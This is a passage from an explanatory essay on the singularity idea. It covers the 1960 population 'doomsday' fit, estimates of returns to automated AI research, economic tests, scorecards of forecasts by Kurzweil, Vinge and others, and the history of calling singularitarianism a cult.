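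He therefore had to choose a threshold. He picked 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. If the relevant quantity doubles every year, a threshold a thousand times lower would put the singularity ten years earlier. The law also summarizes what happened four times in computing, and does not guarantee that a successor will be ready when the current technology levels off.

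### The population that was to become infinite

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbolic curve to the historical growth of the world's population. They predicted in *Science* that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's group suggested that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. They tested the idea on 24 published estimates of world population since the time of Christ. In the best fit, the population was about 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday, with that number of years raised to the power 0.99. This nearly matches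 the dx/dt = kx² row of the table. The typical error was only about 7 per cent. They calculated that Napoleon, using the estimates available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years.

The date was partly a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The fitted value, 2026.87, does fall in the middle of November. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected society to develop a way to control its numbers. The 1960 paper supports this reading, since it proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold families to a little over two children and explicitly made its forecast conditional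 on growth continuing as before.

For decades growth continued as before. Umpleby titled his 1987 follow-up in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still above the formula's curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The population later fell far behind the formula, which gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020. In October 2026 the population was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

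The fit was bound to fail because people take time to have children. Under the formula, the population's doubling time is about half the time remaining, so by the start of 2024 the population would have had to double in less than eighteen months. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960* similarly notes that even in a Garden of Eden, the population could not grow faster than each generation can reproduce. But growth slowed long before it reached that limit. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the model's omission of resource limits. Those limits are probably not the main reason, since birth rates fell most in countries that were getting richer and better fed. For two thousand years, more people had meant faster growth, and that stopped because families chose to have fewer children.

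A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a feedback loop will last. One important difference between AI and population is that copying a program takes seconds, while raising a child takes decades. But the AI loop depends on more research leading to better software, and that link could break too.

### The threshold

Researchers now usually put the argument in terms of a single number, the return on research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the clearest account. It covers what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software while the stock of computer chips stayed the same. The return, r, is the number of times software doubles in power each time the total research ever done on it doubles. A doubling can mean running the same AI with half the computation, or an equally valuable improvement in ability.

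A toy example shows why r = 1 is the threshold. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling requires only three papers and the one after that 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, the infinite series ends after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if it gets harder faster than the workforce grows.

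Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, so progress could be alarming even while it slows. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the formula reaches infinity in under three months.

The same threshold appears in the table of growth laws. If AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the power of the software, then the total research done, x, follows dx/dt = kx^r.

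Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. The research group Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought added an allowance for gains in ability that these figures leave out, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power was also growing when the historical gains were made. The slowest and fastest rows in the table correspond to these two values.

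Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked a question closer to the present, whether AI's current help with research is enough to make progress speed up without more people or more chips. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

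- The return on research is about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources that go into improving them have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of ability to better algorithms is about 6.5 on their scale.
- The gain in research effort from one more index point is the number nobody knows. For the product to exceed 1, it must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the third quantity from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold; the engineers would have had to report about a tenfold gain to meet it. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high,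 but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

They acknowledge that their verdict is fragile. They took the tripling of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 estimate, but also cite a 2026 estimate of a tenfold increase a year. If the second figure is right and nothing else changes, the return on research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent would be enough.

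### What AI contributes to AI research

Most evidence on this subject is self-reported by workers or companies. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, and that by April 2026 its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the previous year's models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, see a clear upward trend of uncertain size. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and workers can misjudge their own speed. An influential METR study found that AI tools in early 2025 slowed experienced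 programmers down.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a more specific ability it calls experimental research taste, which means designing useful experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Each AI model was given a research problem, such as choosing the best data with which to train a small language model. The model could only describe experiments in words. A separate AI, the same one in every trial, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, so a model gained nothing from being a good programmer. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip and 120 hours overall.

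Jaffe and Sherburn built eight problems and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts tried each problem, with the same coding AI and the same limits but no AI help with their thinking. Each model's score compares it with the best expert on each problem. A model scores 2 if it reaches the same result with half the computing time.

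GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best score doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's score, because results varied enormously between problems.

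The three-month figure takes computing time into account. When they looked only at the quality of the final results, they found no acceleration. Quality relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends are compatible if the last part of each problem is the hardest, so that a slightly better researcher reaches an expert's final score much sooner. The models are quickly becoming more efficient at matching a good human's results, but their ability to surpass those results is improving more slowly.

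Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The humans' submissions contained no new components either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention, or most useful research may not need one. The models had other weaknesses. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, rarely repeated an experiment to check that an improvement was not luck, whereas the strongest humans did so from the start.

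Real research also often lacks the quick, reliable measure of progress that came with each of these problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving.

Jaffe and Sherburn applied their trend to two existing models, in what they call naive extrapolations. In the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the path to superintelligence, the chance that improving taste alone would produce a runaway rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They also added taste to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who had left it out. Progress would then sustain itself across most of the plausible range, provided that AI ran the laboratory entirely. It would not if a third of research spending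 still went to human researchers and more than about 30 per cent went to experiments.

Recent companies look more like the second case. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments. Automating most of the research may therefore do much less than automating all of it.

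### Diminishing returns and the limits of computing

Diminishing returns are the oldest objection. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that steady progress takes ever more researchers, because the easy discoveries come first. Defenders of the explosion accept this but reply that AI would also supply ever more researchers. That reply is sound but incomplete, so the argument has moved to the value of r. Forethought concedes that r must fall to zero as software nears the best that a given stock of chips can do, but sees no reason why that limit should lie just above human level.

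Cunningham and colleagues say progress could stall earlier, because AI may improve some parts of the process and not others. If a computation has two necessary stages that take equally long and AI makes one of them almost instant, the whole computation runs only about twice as fast. They expect growth spurts in which progress speeds up until the unimproved part holds it back.

A shortage of computing power could also stop progress from running away. A million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Better research taste would also help, because researchers who choose experiments well need fewer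 of them.

The reply holds only if small experiments are a reliable guide to large systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms help mainly at large scale. If so, even a brilliant automated laboratory would have to wait for more chips before its ideas did much good. They also report an inconclusive attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing. This is the most serious technical objection, and the one where an experiment would help most. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing and seeing which teams get furthest.

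### Slow experiments

Some experiments take time even for a very clever experimenter. Training a leading AI model can take months, and each round of improvement takes at least as long as its slowest step. Forethought answers that developers can use some of each improvement to save time. If training becomes thirty times as efficient, they can build a model with ten times the effective computing in a third of the time. If every run is shorter than the last, even an endless series of runs can take a finite total time, as in the speed explosion. Developers could also improve a model after its main training, which takes less time.

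This works for software because its experiments are computations, but not for a drug trial or a chip factory. Much of technology could therefore still advance at its usual pace during an intelligence explosion in software, at least until the machines found ways around the physical delays.

Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between narrow abilities, which improve algorithms, and broad ones, which the wider economy needs. They think a runaway is more likely in the narrow ones, especially in mathematics, software and other work that a computer can check quickly. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophy paper, requires a singularity hypothesis to name a quantity that grows ever faster and to claim that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history. A runaway in algorithms alone would meet the first requirement but might not meet the second, so it might not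 count as a singularity in this sense.

### Economic bottlenecks and Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. He argued that whether one occurs depends on how easily computing can replace other things. If it replaces them easily, cheap computing takes over more and more of the economy and growth speeds up without limit. Otherwise, the things computers cannot make cheaper, such as housing and personal care, take up a growing share of spending and hold growth back.

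Each possibility should show up in economic data before a singularity. People should spend a rising share of their money on information goods as prices fall. Productivity should grow faster each decade, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital instead of to workers. Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. The trends that did point towards a singularity were so slow that the threshold was roughly a century away, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

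His tests are valuable because they could have shown the opposite, but his data predate current AI systems. More recent figures do not show a boom either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three.

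A defender can reply that these statistics measure the wrong thing, because if AI research runs away first, the rest of the economy will show little change until the results reach it. This is a fair answer to anyone who uses Nordhaus's tests to rule out an intelligence explosion. It does not help those who say the whole economy has already begun to transform, because the tests would detect that.

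The economy could also drive AI progress, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. The revenue of AI companies has been growing about threefold a year, although outside investors still pay for most of their spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can sustain acceleration even where research alone cannot. But it can run only as fast as companies can build, and they need permission to build. Local opposition, which Chalmers would have classed as a defeater, led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

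## How have the predictions fared?

The argument for an intelligence explosion needs no date, but many of the people who believed it gave one. The earliest dates passed long ago. In a 1957 speech that he wrote with Allen Newell, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He added that they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) puts the horizon for these changes at about ten years. In a passage that *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* quotes, the two men also predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

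In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) suggests that he may have been wrong only about the timing. That is a generous reading, because the deadline was part of the prediction. Open Philanthropy (2016) found that this kind of optimism was widespread in the field's early years. One possible cause is that researchers knew they didn't understand how people think, but most expected to find out within a few years.

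Good was more careful than Simon. He wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but a forecaster who gives slightly better than even odds should be wrong nearly half the time, so his miss is weaker evidence against him than the missed 1985 deadline is against Simon.

In 1993 Vinge acknowledged the poor record of earlier predictions, citing the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Because a forecast of "thirty years from now" can be postponed indefinitely, Vinge named calendar years and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Shortly before that period began, the novelist Bruce Sterling made fun of the dates in a talk summarised by Long Now (2004), observing that the world was still intelligible. When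 friends later asked whether the singularity was on schedule, Vinge (2010) answered that he still held to the same range, which now has four years left.

### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil is the easiest to score because he made far more dated predictions than any of these men. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the worlds of 2009 and 2019 in long lists of statements. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong divided the 2009 material into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group graded them separately through Youtopia, a website where volunteers collected points. In 2020, 34 volunteers did the same for 105 predictions about 2019. Kurzweil had already graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*.

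| Graders | Predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | – |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |

The gap between the first row and the others comes partly from how the predictions were split and counted. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so a failed prediction of new technology and a safe remark that most roads would stay the same together scored 50 per cent. Splitting can also lower his score. Five of the 2019 predictions, all about virtual reality or lifelike contact at a distance, were rejected outright by every volunteer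 who graded them, so he lost five marks for what was largely one mistake.

Kurzweil also had reasons to grade his own predictions generously. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* noted that his enterprises, including Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training, depended on the credibility of his vision. Armstrong called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Armstrong thought that getting even 30 per cent right was much better than chance, because most of the predictions were specific and the world could have turned out in many other ways.

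The programmer Dan Luu graded Kurzweil most harshly. In *futurist predictions*, Luu found 7 per cent accuracy in a Wikipedia list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as proof of 86 per cent accuracy. By the same standards, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, and the programmer Steve Yegge, who mostly wrote about the industry he worked in, 50 per cent. Kurzweil was therefore about as accurate as other professional futurists, who did much worse than people with detailed knowledge of one field.

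Luu traced the errors to Kurzweil's habit of extending curves without asking what produced them. When Kurzweil forecast faster-than-exponential growth in computer performance, chip designers already expected the opposite, and lecturers were teaching undergraduates why.

A commenter on Armstrong's results noticed a pattern that matters for the singularity: Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Live captions, everyday machine translation and the wide use of neural networks all arrived, some of them close to 2019, although software trends in 1999 gave little reason to expect them. He was sometimes right for the wrong reason. He predicted that most meetings and most teaching would be remote by 2019, which happened in 2020 because of the pandemic.

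His worst predictions were about the economy and lifespan. He predicted that cheap computing would bring "continued economic expansion" in 2009, but there was a deep recession that year. Alex Knapp of *Forbes* reviewed the 2009 predictions and found most of them wrong, and *The New Atlantis* named this one its favourite item in his review.

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. From then on, a person's remaining life expectancy would rise each year. Luu found that life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that most of the worldwide gain came from removing causes of unusually early death. By 2016, fifteen years after the original prediction, Kurzweil had pushed the date back eighteen years, from 2011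 to 2029.

### Scoring the sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". That was true at the time, and Simon's prediction for 1985 turned out to be wrong. But Dreyfus was describing the programs of his day and did not say how long they would remain bad at chess. Programs soon reached amateur level, so anyone who took his remark as a limit on computers would also have been wrong.

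Sterling's record is mixed. He was right in 2004 that the world was still intelligible and that faster computer networks had done nothing for the supply of water. He also said that the singularity, like an idea from the dot-com bubble, had "no business model", but twenty-two years later, companies that say they are building towards it have some of the fastest-growing revenues in business.

Sceptics who want credit for being right need to say in advance what would prove them wrong, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks has done. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, with dates that run to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his annual reviews of those predictions.

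### Who guessed too low

The best recent evidence on both camps comes from the writer Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing the hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd found that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

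Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. The scenario *AI 2027* was one of the more accurate forecasts, though many people thought it wildly aggressive when it appeared. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace it predicted.

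AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

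Todd's verdict on company leaders looks kinder than that of AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that follows the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and found one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It marked these four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
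- Amodei had expected AI to write 90 per cent of code by 2025.
- Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

Five forecasts chosen because they attracted attention can't establish how accurate anyone is. The two verdicts also conflict less than they seem to, because the website counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. Todd's rule is more useful for planning, but Hinton's prediction still fails under it.

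Todd's comparison is limited too, because most of his questions concern AI's test scores and revenue, which forecasters underestimated. Most of them, Todd included, expected AI to have little effect on national income and employment by now, and they were about right.

### AI in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems and was arguably the most famous open question in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day. The researchers' median predicted date for such an event was 28 years later.

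This was not an isolated success. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. That pace is about sixteen times the previous record of four in a single year. If it continues, the remaining problems, at most 68, will be resolved in little more than a year. By the end of 2027, either nearly all of the top 100 will be resolved or the remaining ones will have proved harder.

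The successes were also cheap. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimated very roughly that each result in OpenAI's October release cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and released results on 372 of them. It counts 63 per cent of these as full solutions. Fully solving even one of the best of these problems would secure a mathematician a career. But the model made no publishable progress on more than nine-tenths of the problems it tried.

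These results have changed little outside mathematics so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly, but the speedup is so small that he does not expect anyone to adopt it soon. He expects practical uses eventually, once people or machines have absorbed the new ideas, because mathematics has usually become useful that way.

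The evidence from other fields is weaker. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, before the autumn's results, looked at software flaws and mathematics. Researchers were finding many more flaws than a year earlier, but the rise was smaller for severe flaws and much smaller for flaws that attackers used. AI accounted for most of the extra discoveries in some programs but only a small share in others, such as the browser Firefox. In mathematics, submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year, though more papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge.

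The economy has not taken off. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year, and no large economy is growing that fast. Life expectancy hasn't taken off either. Luu plotted it from 1950 onwards and found a roughly straight line that later began to flatten.

### What would count against each version

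The autumn's mathematical results are good evidence for the core claim about accelerating change, at least in one field. Kurzweil's prediction record is evidence against the strong claim that smooth curves let a forecaster say when particular inventions will arrive. Two of his famous predictions are still outstanding, that AI will match human intelligence in 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045.

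The first forecast can be tested if people agree on a test beforehand. Researchers could give the same month-long assignments from fifty occupations to AI systems and to experienced workers, and have judges grade the results without knowing who produced them. If the workers still do better in most of the occupations at the end of 2029, the forecast has failed. His postponed date for life expectancy also falls in 2029, and official statistics will show whether he was right. Life expectancy would have to rise by more than a year annually for several years in a row, since the end of a pandemic can add a year all at once.

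The 2045 date is harder to check because there is no unit for measuring the billionfold increase in intelligence that Kurzweil predicted for that year. Computing power can be measured, and a billionfold increase in it is about thirty doublings, which would take thirty years at one doubling a year and sixty years at one every two years. If computing power per dollar took two years or more to double throughout the decade to 2035, then by the end of that decade the curve could no longer support the 2045 date.

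Vinge's forecast is stricter than Kurzweil's for 2029. It requires creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", so the event would have missed his window if people still beat every machine at even one important kind of thinking on 31 December 2030. Vinge said only that a miss would surprise him, so it would not strictly prove him wrong.

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge gave a new cause for the stalled progress he had described in 1993. In this "Age of Failed Dreams", human engineers still have to write software, and ever larger projects collapse because nobody can make use of the available computing power. Customers then stop wanting better chips, and manufacturers stop improving them. By 2040, retired programmers are asking where the singularity is. So far the opposite has happened. AI writes much of the code at the companies that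 develop it, and they buy all the chips they can get. If, at any date, buyers cancelled chip orders en masse because they could find no use for the chips, that would be a serious sign against Vinge's prediction of a singularity.

Vinge's claim about the horizon can also be partly tested. He wrote that events after the singularity would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". If people were close to such a point, their forecasts should be getting worse. The surprise in mathematics fits that description. But Todd found that his forecasts improved after 2025, once he had corrected two ordinary mistakes. He had expected progress to slow towards its pre-2024 pace, and he had misread test scores, on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Correcting such mistakes would not help if the events were unimaginable. If careful forecasters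 can still predict AI progress a year ahead in 2030, the horizon will be further off than Vinge thought.

Good's deadline for an intelligence explosion passed without one, and Chalmers's "within centuries" won't expire in the lifetime of anyone now living, so a fair test has to start from an event instead of a calendar year. Once a company has handed nearly all its AI research to machines, outsiders could time how long each doubling in the power of its software takes with the stock of chips held fixed. If three or four doublings in a row each took longer than the last, that would be strong evidence against an intelligence explosion. If no company has managed the handover by 2040, that would count against the people who say it is close, but not against Good's reasoning about what would follow.

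Some company leaders say that the singularity has already begun, and whether this can be tested depends on what they mean. If they mean that the whole economy has started to transform, growth in the countries that use AI most should leave its usual range within a few years, and ordinary growth through 2030 would be strong evidence against them. But they may mean only that AI is improving faster than they can follow, which is a claim about themselves that no statistic will refute.

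## Who first called it a cult, and what did they mean?

Many of the first people to compare the singularity with religion believed it was coming. *Godling's Glossary*, an irreverent Extropian dictionary, defined the singularity as "The Techno-Rapture". Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture, Christ will lift the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The dictionary was circulating by December 1996, when Yudkowsky cited its definition of a transhuman as "A human staring into a magnifying glass". In the movement's official lexicon, More (2001) defined the singularity seriously but listed "hubris" as the collective noun for Extropians.

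McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, had already used a harsher word, calling the Extropians "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". He counted about 360 paying members. They had T-shirts, a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake that one member liked to end with a leap. Some had taken new names, including More, who grew up as Max O'Connor. But nobody in the article seems to be under anyone's control. More told McClellan he would rather Romana Machado, a prominent member, not be interviewed, but she talked to McClellan at length anyway. McClellan was writing about a lifestyle, used "cult" roughly as in "cult film", and never mentioned the singularity.

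*alt.culture*, a guide to 1990s trends, listed the Extropians as a "mini-cult of fewer than 500 members" and called More their "guiding light". Troyan (1997) copied the entry to the Extropians' email list that June, replying to a member who thought the label fairly accurate because he took "cult" to mean a small group of like-minded people. Aegis (1997), in *Extropian cult listing*, joked that More's frozen head would become a shrine and that in two thousand years he would be a saint. That March, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, a group that ran a web-design business and was also called a cult, had killed themselves in California because they believed a spacecraft would collect them.

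### "Singularity-worship"

On 30 November 1996 Yudkowsky, who was seventeen, asked members of the list to help him write a form letter introducing the singularity to the public. His fifteen-point outline (Yudkowsky 1996) began with the doubling of computer power as an "attention-catcher" and used the threat of doomsday to hold the reader's attention. In the last two points, he offered the singularity as an "Interim Meaning of Life" and announced that history was about to end. The "sole goal" was for the idea to "infect a majority of the human race ASAP", and he did not want to discuss whether the ideas were true. He also wanted to avoid the word "Extropian" where possible, because he and the other members were packaging "the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon".

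Less than two hours later, Damien Sullivan applied the word to the singularity itself, writing that some members might think the strong concept of it "more cultish than general extropianism". He also asked how peasants in Bangladesh and Africa were likely to respond to the package. His message is one of the earliest surviving uses of the label against the singularity, an idea he went on discussing with interest for years.

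Anders Sandberg, who later identified nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, was angrier. Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, quoted his complaint that many Extropians saw the singularity as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself". Sandberg thought it had no more support than Marx's claim that the dictatorship of the proletariat was inevitable, and he asked for a well-researched paper. Forste agreed and wrote of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". Another message in the argument warned that the concept could lead to "cultishness, and passivity".

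Yudkowsky conceded in his reply that his enthusiasm "looks like religious ecstasy" to others, but said that his views came from experience of minds both cleverer and slower than his own, and owed nothing to the tradition of the Apocalypse. He rejected the charge of passivity because people still had to build smarter minds, as soon as possible, before those minds could handle everything else. His reply was much weaker when he told his critics that every argument against the singularity was "derived from your merely human mind". By that standard, no human could produce evidence against the singularity, and his own arguments would be disqualified too. He did admit that he might be as wrong as his critics.

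Later that month Hara Ra (1996) replaced "Powers" with "God" in a passage where Yudkowsky asked whether ethics would bind superhuman "Powers", and declared that the discussion had become theology. The substitution proves little, because a text about any authority, such as a government, would read as theology after the same change.

Yudkowsky gave up part of his defence the following August. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (Yudkowsky, 1997), he reported that a professor he knew had read his essay on the singularity, liked it, and said that perhaps he would retire. Yudkowsky now admitted that the idea "CAN lead to passivity", a warning he attributed to Sandberg, and asked how to present the idea better. Sandberg (1997) suggested distinguishing passive optimism, the belief that things will get better by themselves, from active optimism, the belief that people can make them better. The professor's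 remark was a single anecdote and may have been a joke, but it changed Yudkowsky's mind, which is difficult to reconcile with his "merely human mind" argument of eight months earlier.

### The rapture of the nerds

The most durable version of the joke comes from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), in which, according to the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". People who quote the line as MacLeod's verdict usually leave out the plot. In the novel, the believers are right that the singularity will happen, and the minds it produces are conscious. The phrase shows how the enemies of these posthumans talk about them. Those enemies are a socialist utopia of thirty billion people, whose philosophy Shalizi, in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, described as nihilism based on the belief that might makes right.

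Stewart Brand (1999) wrote in *The Singularity* that some enthusiasts had by then agreed on 2035, give or take a few years, as the date of what they themselves called the "techno-rapture". Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, gave the same year as the most common guess and explained the calculation behind it. They estimated that a human brain had about 50,000 times the raw power of the computers that an employer could buy in 1998 for the cost of hiring one engineer. If computing power for the price doubled every two years, computers would close the gap in about 32 years, by 2030, five years before the popular date. Readers can dispute every number in this calculation, which they could not do if the date came from a revelation.

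Brand worried less about passivity than about haste, which he thought the prospect of a singularity was already making look like a virtue, so that people would come to regard reckless acts as "swift and decisive action". Belief in a singularity might lead a professor to retire and an engineer to hurry, and a critic who objects to both effects needs evidence about both kinds of people.

The novelist Doctorow (2005), in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, compared Kurzweil's ideas to a religion in detail. In his description, believers must keep their bodies pure and live long enough to reach the moment when they shed their flesh and their minds ascend. Doctorow could not decide whether this was a technical or a spiritual belief system. He also questioned Kurzweil's proposal, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, to use simulated evolution to find a working computer model of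 a human brain. Doctorow objected that evolution needs some way to select the better candidates, and nobody knew how a machine could tell which of a trillion models was closest to a conscious mind. Kurzweil admitted that this was "a sleight of hand" and said that his new book dealt with the problem by studying the brain region by region.

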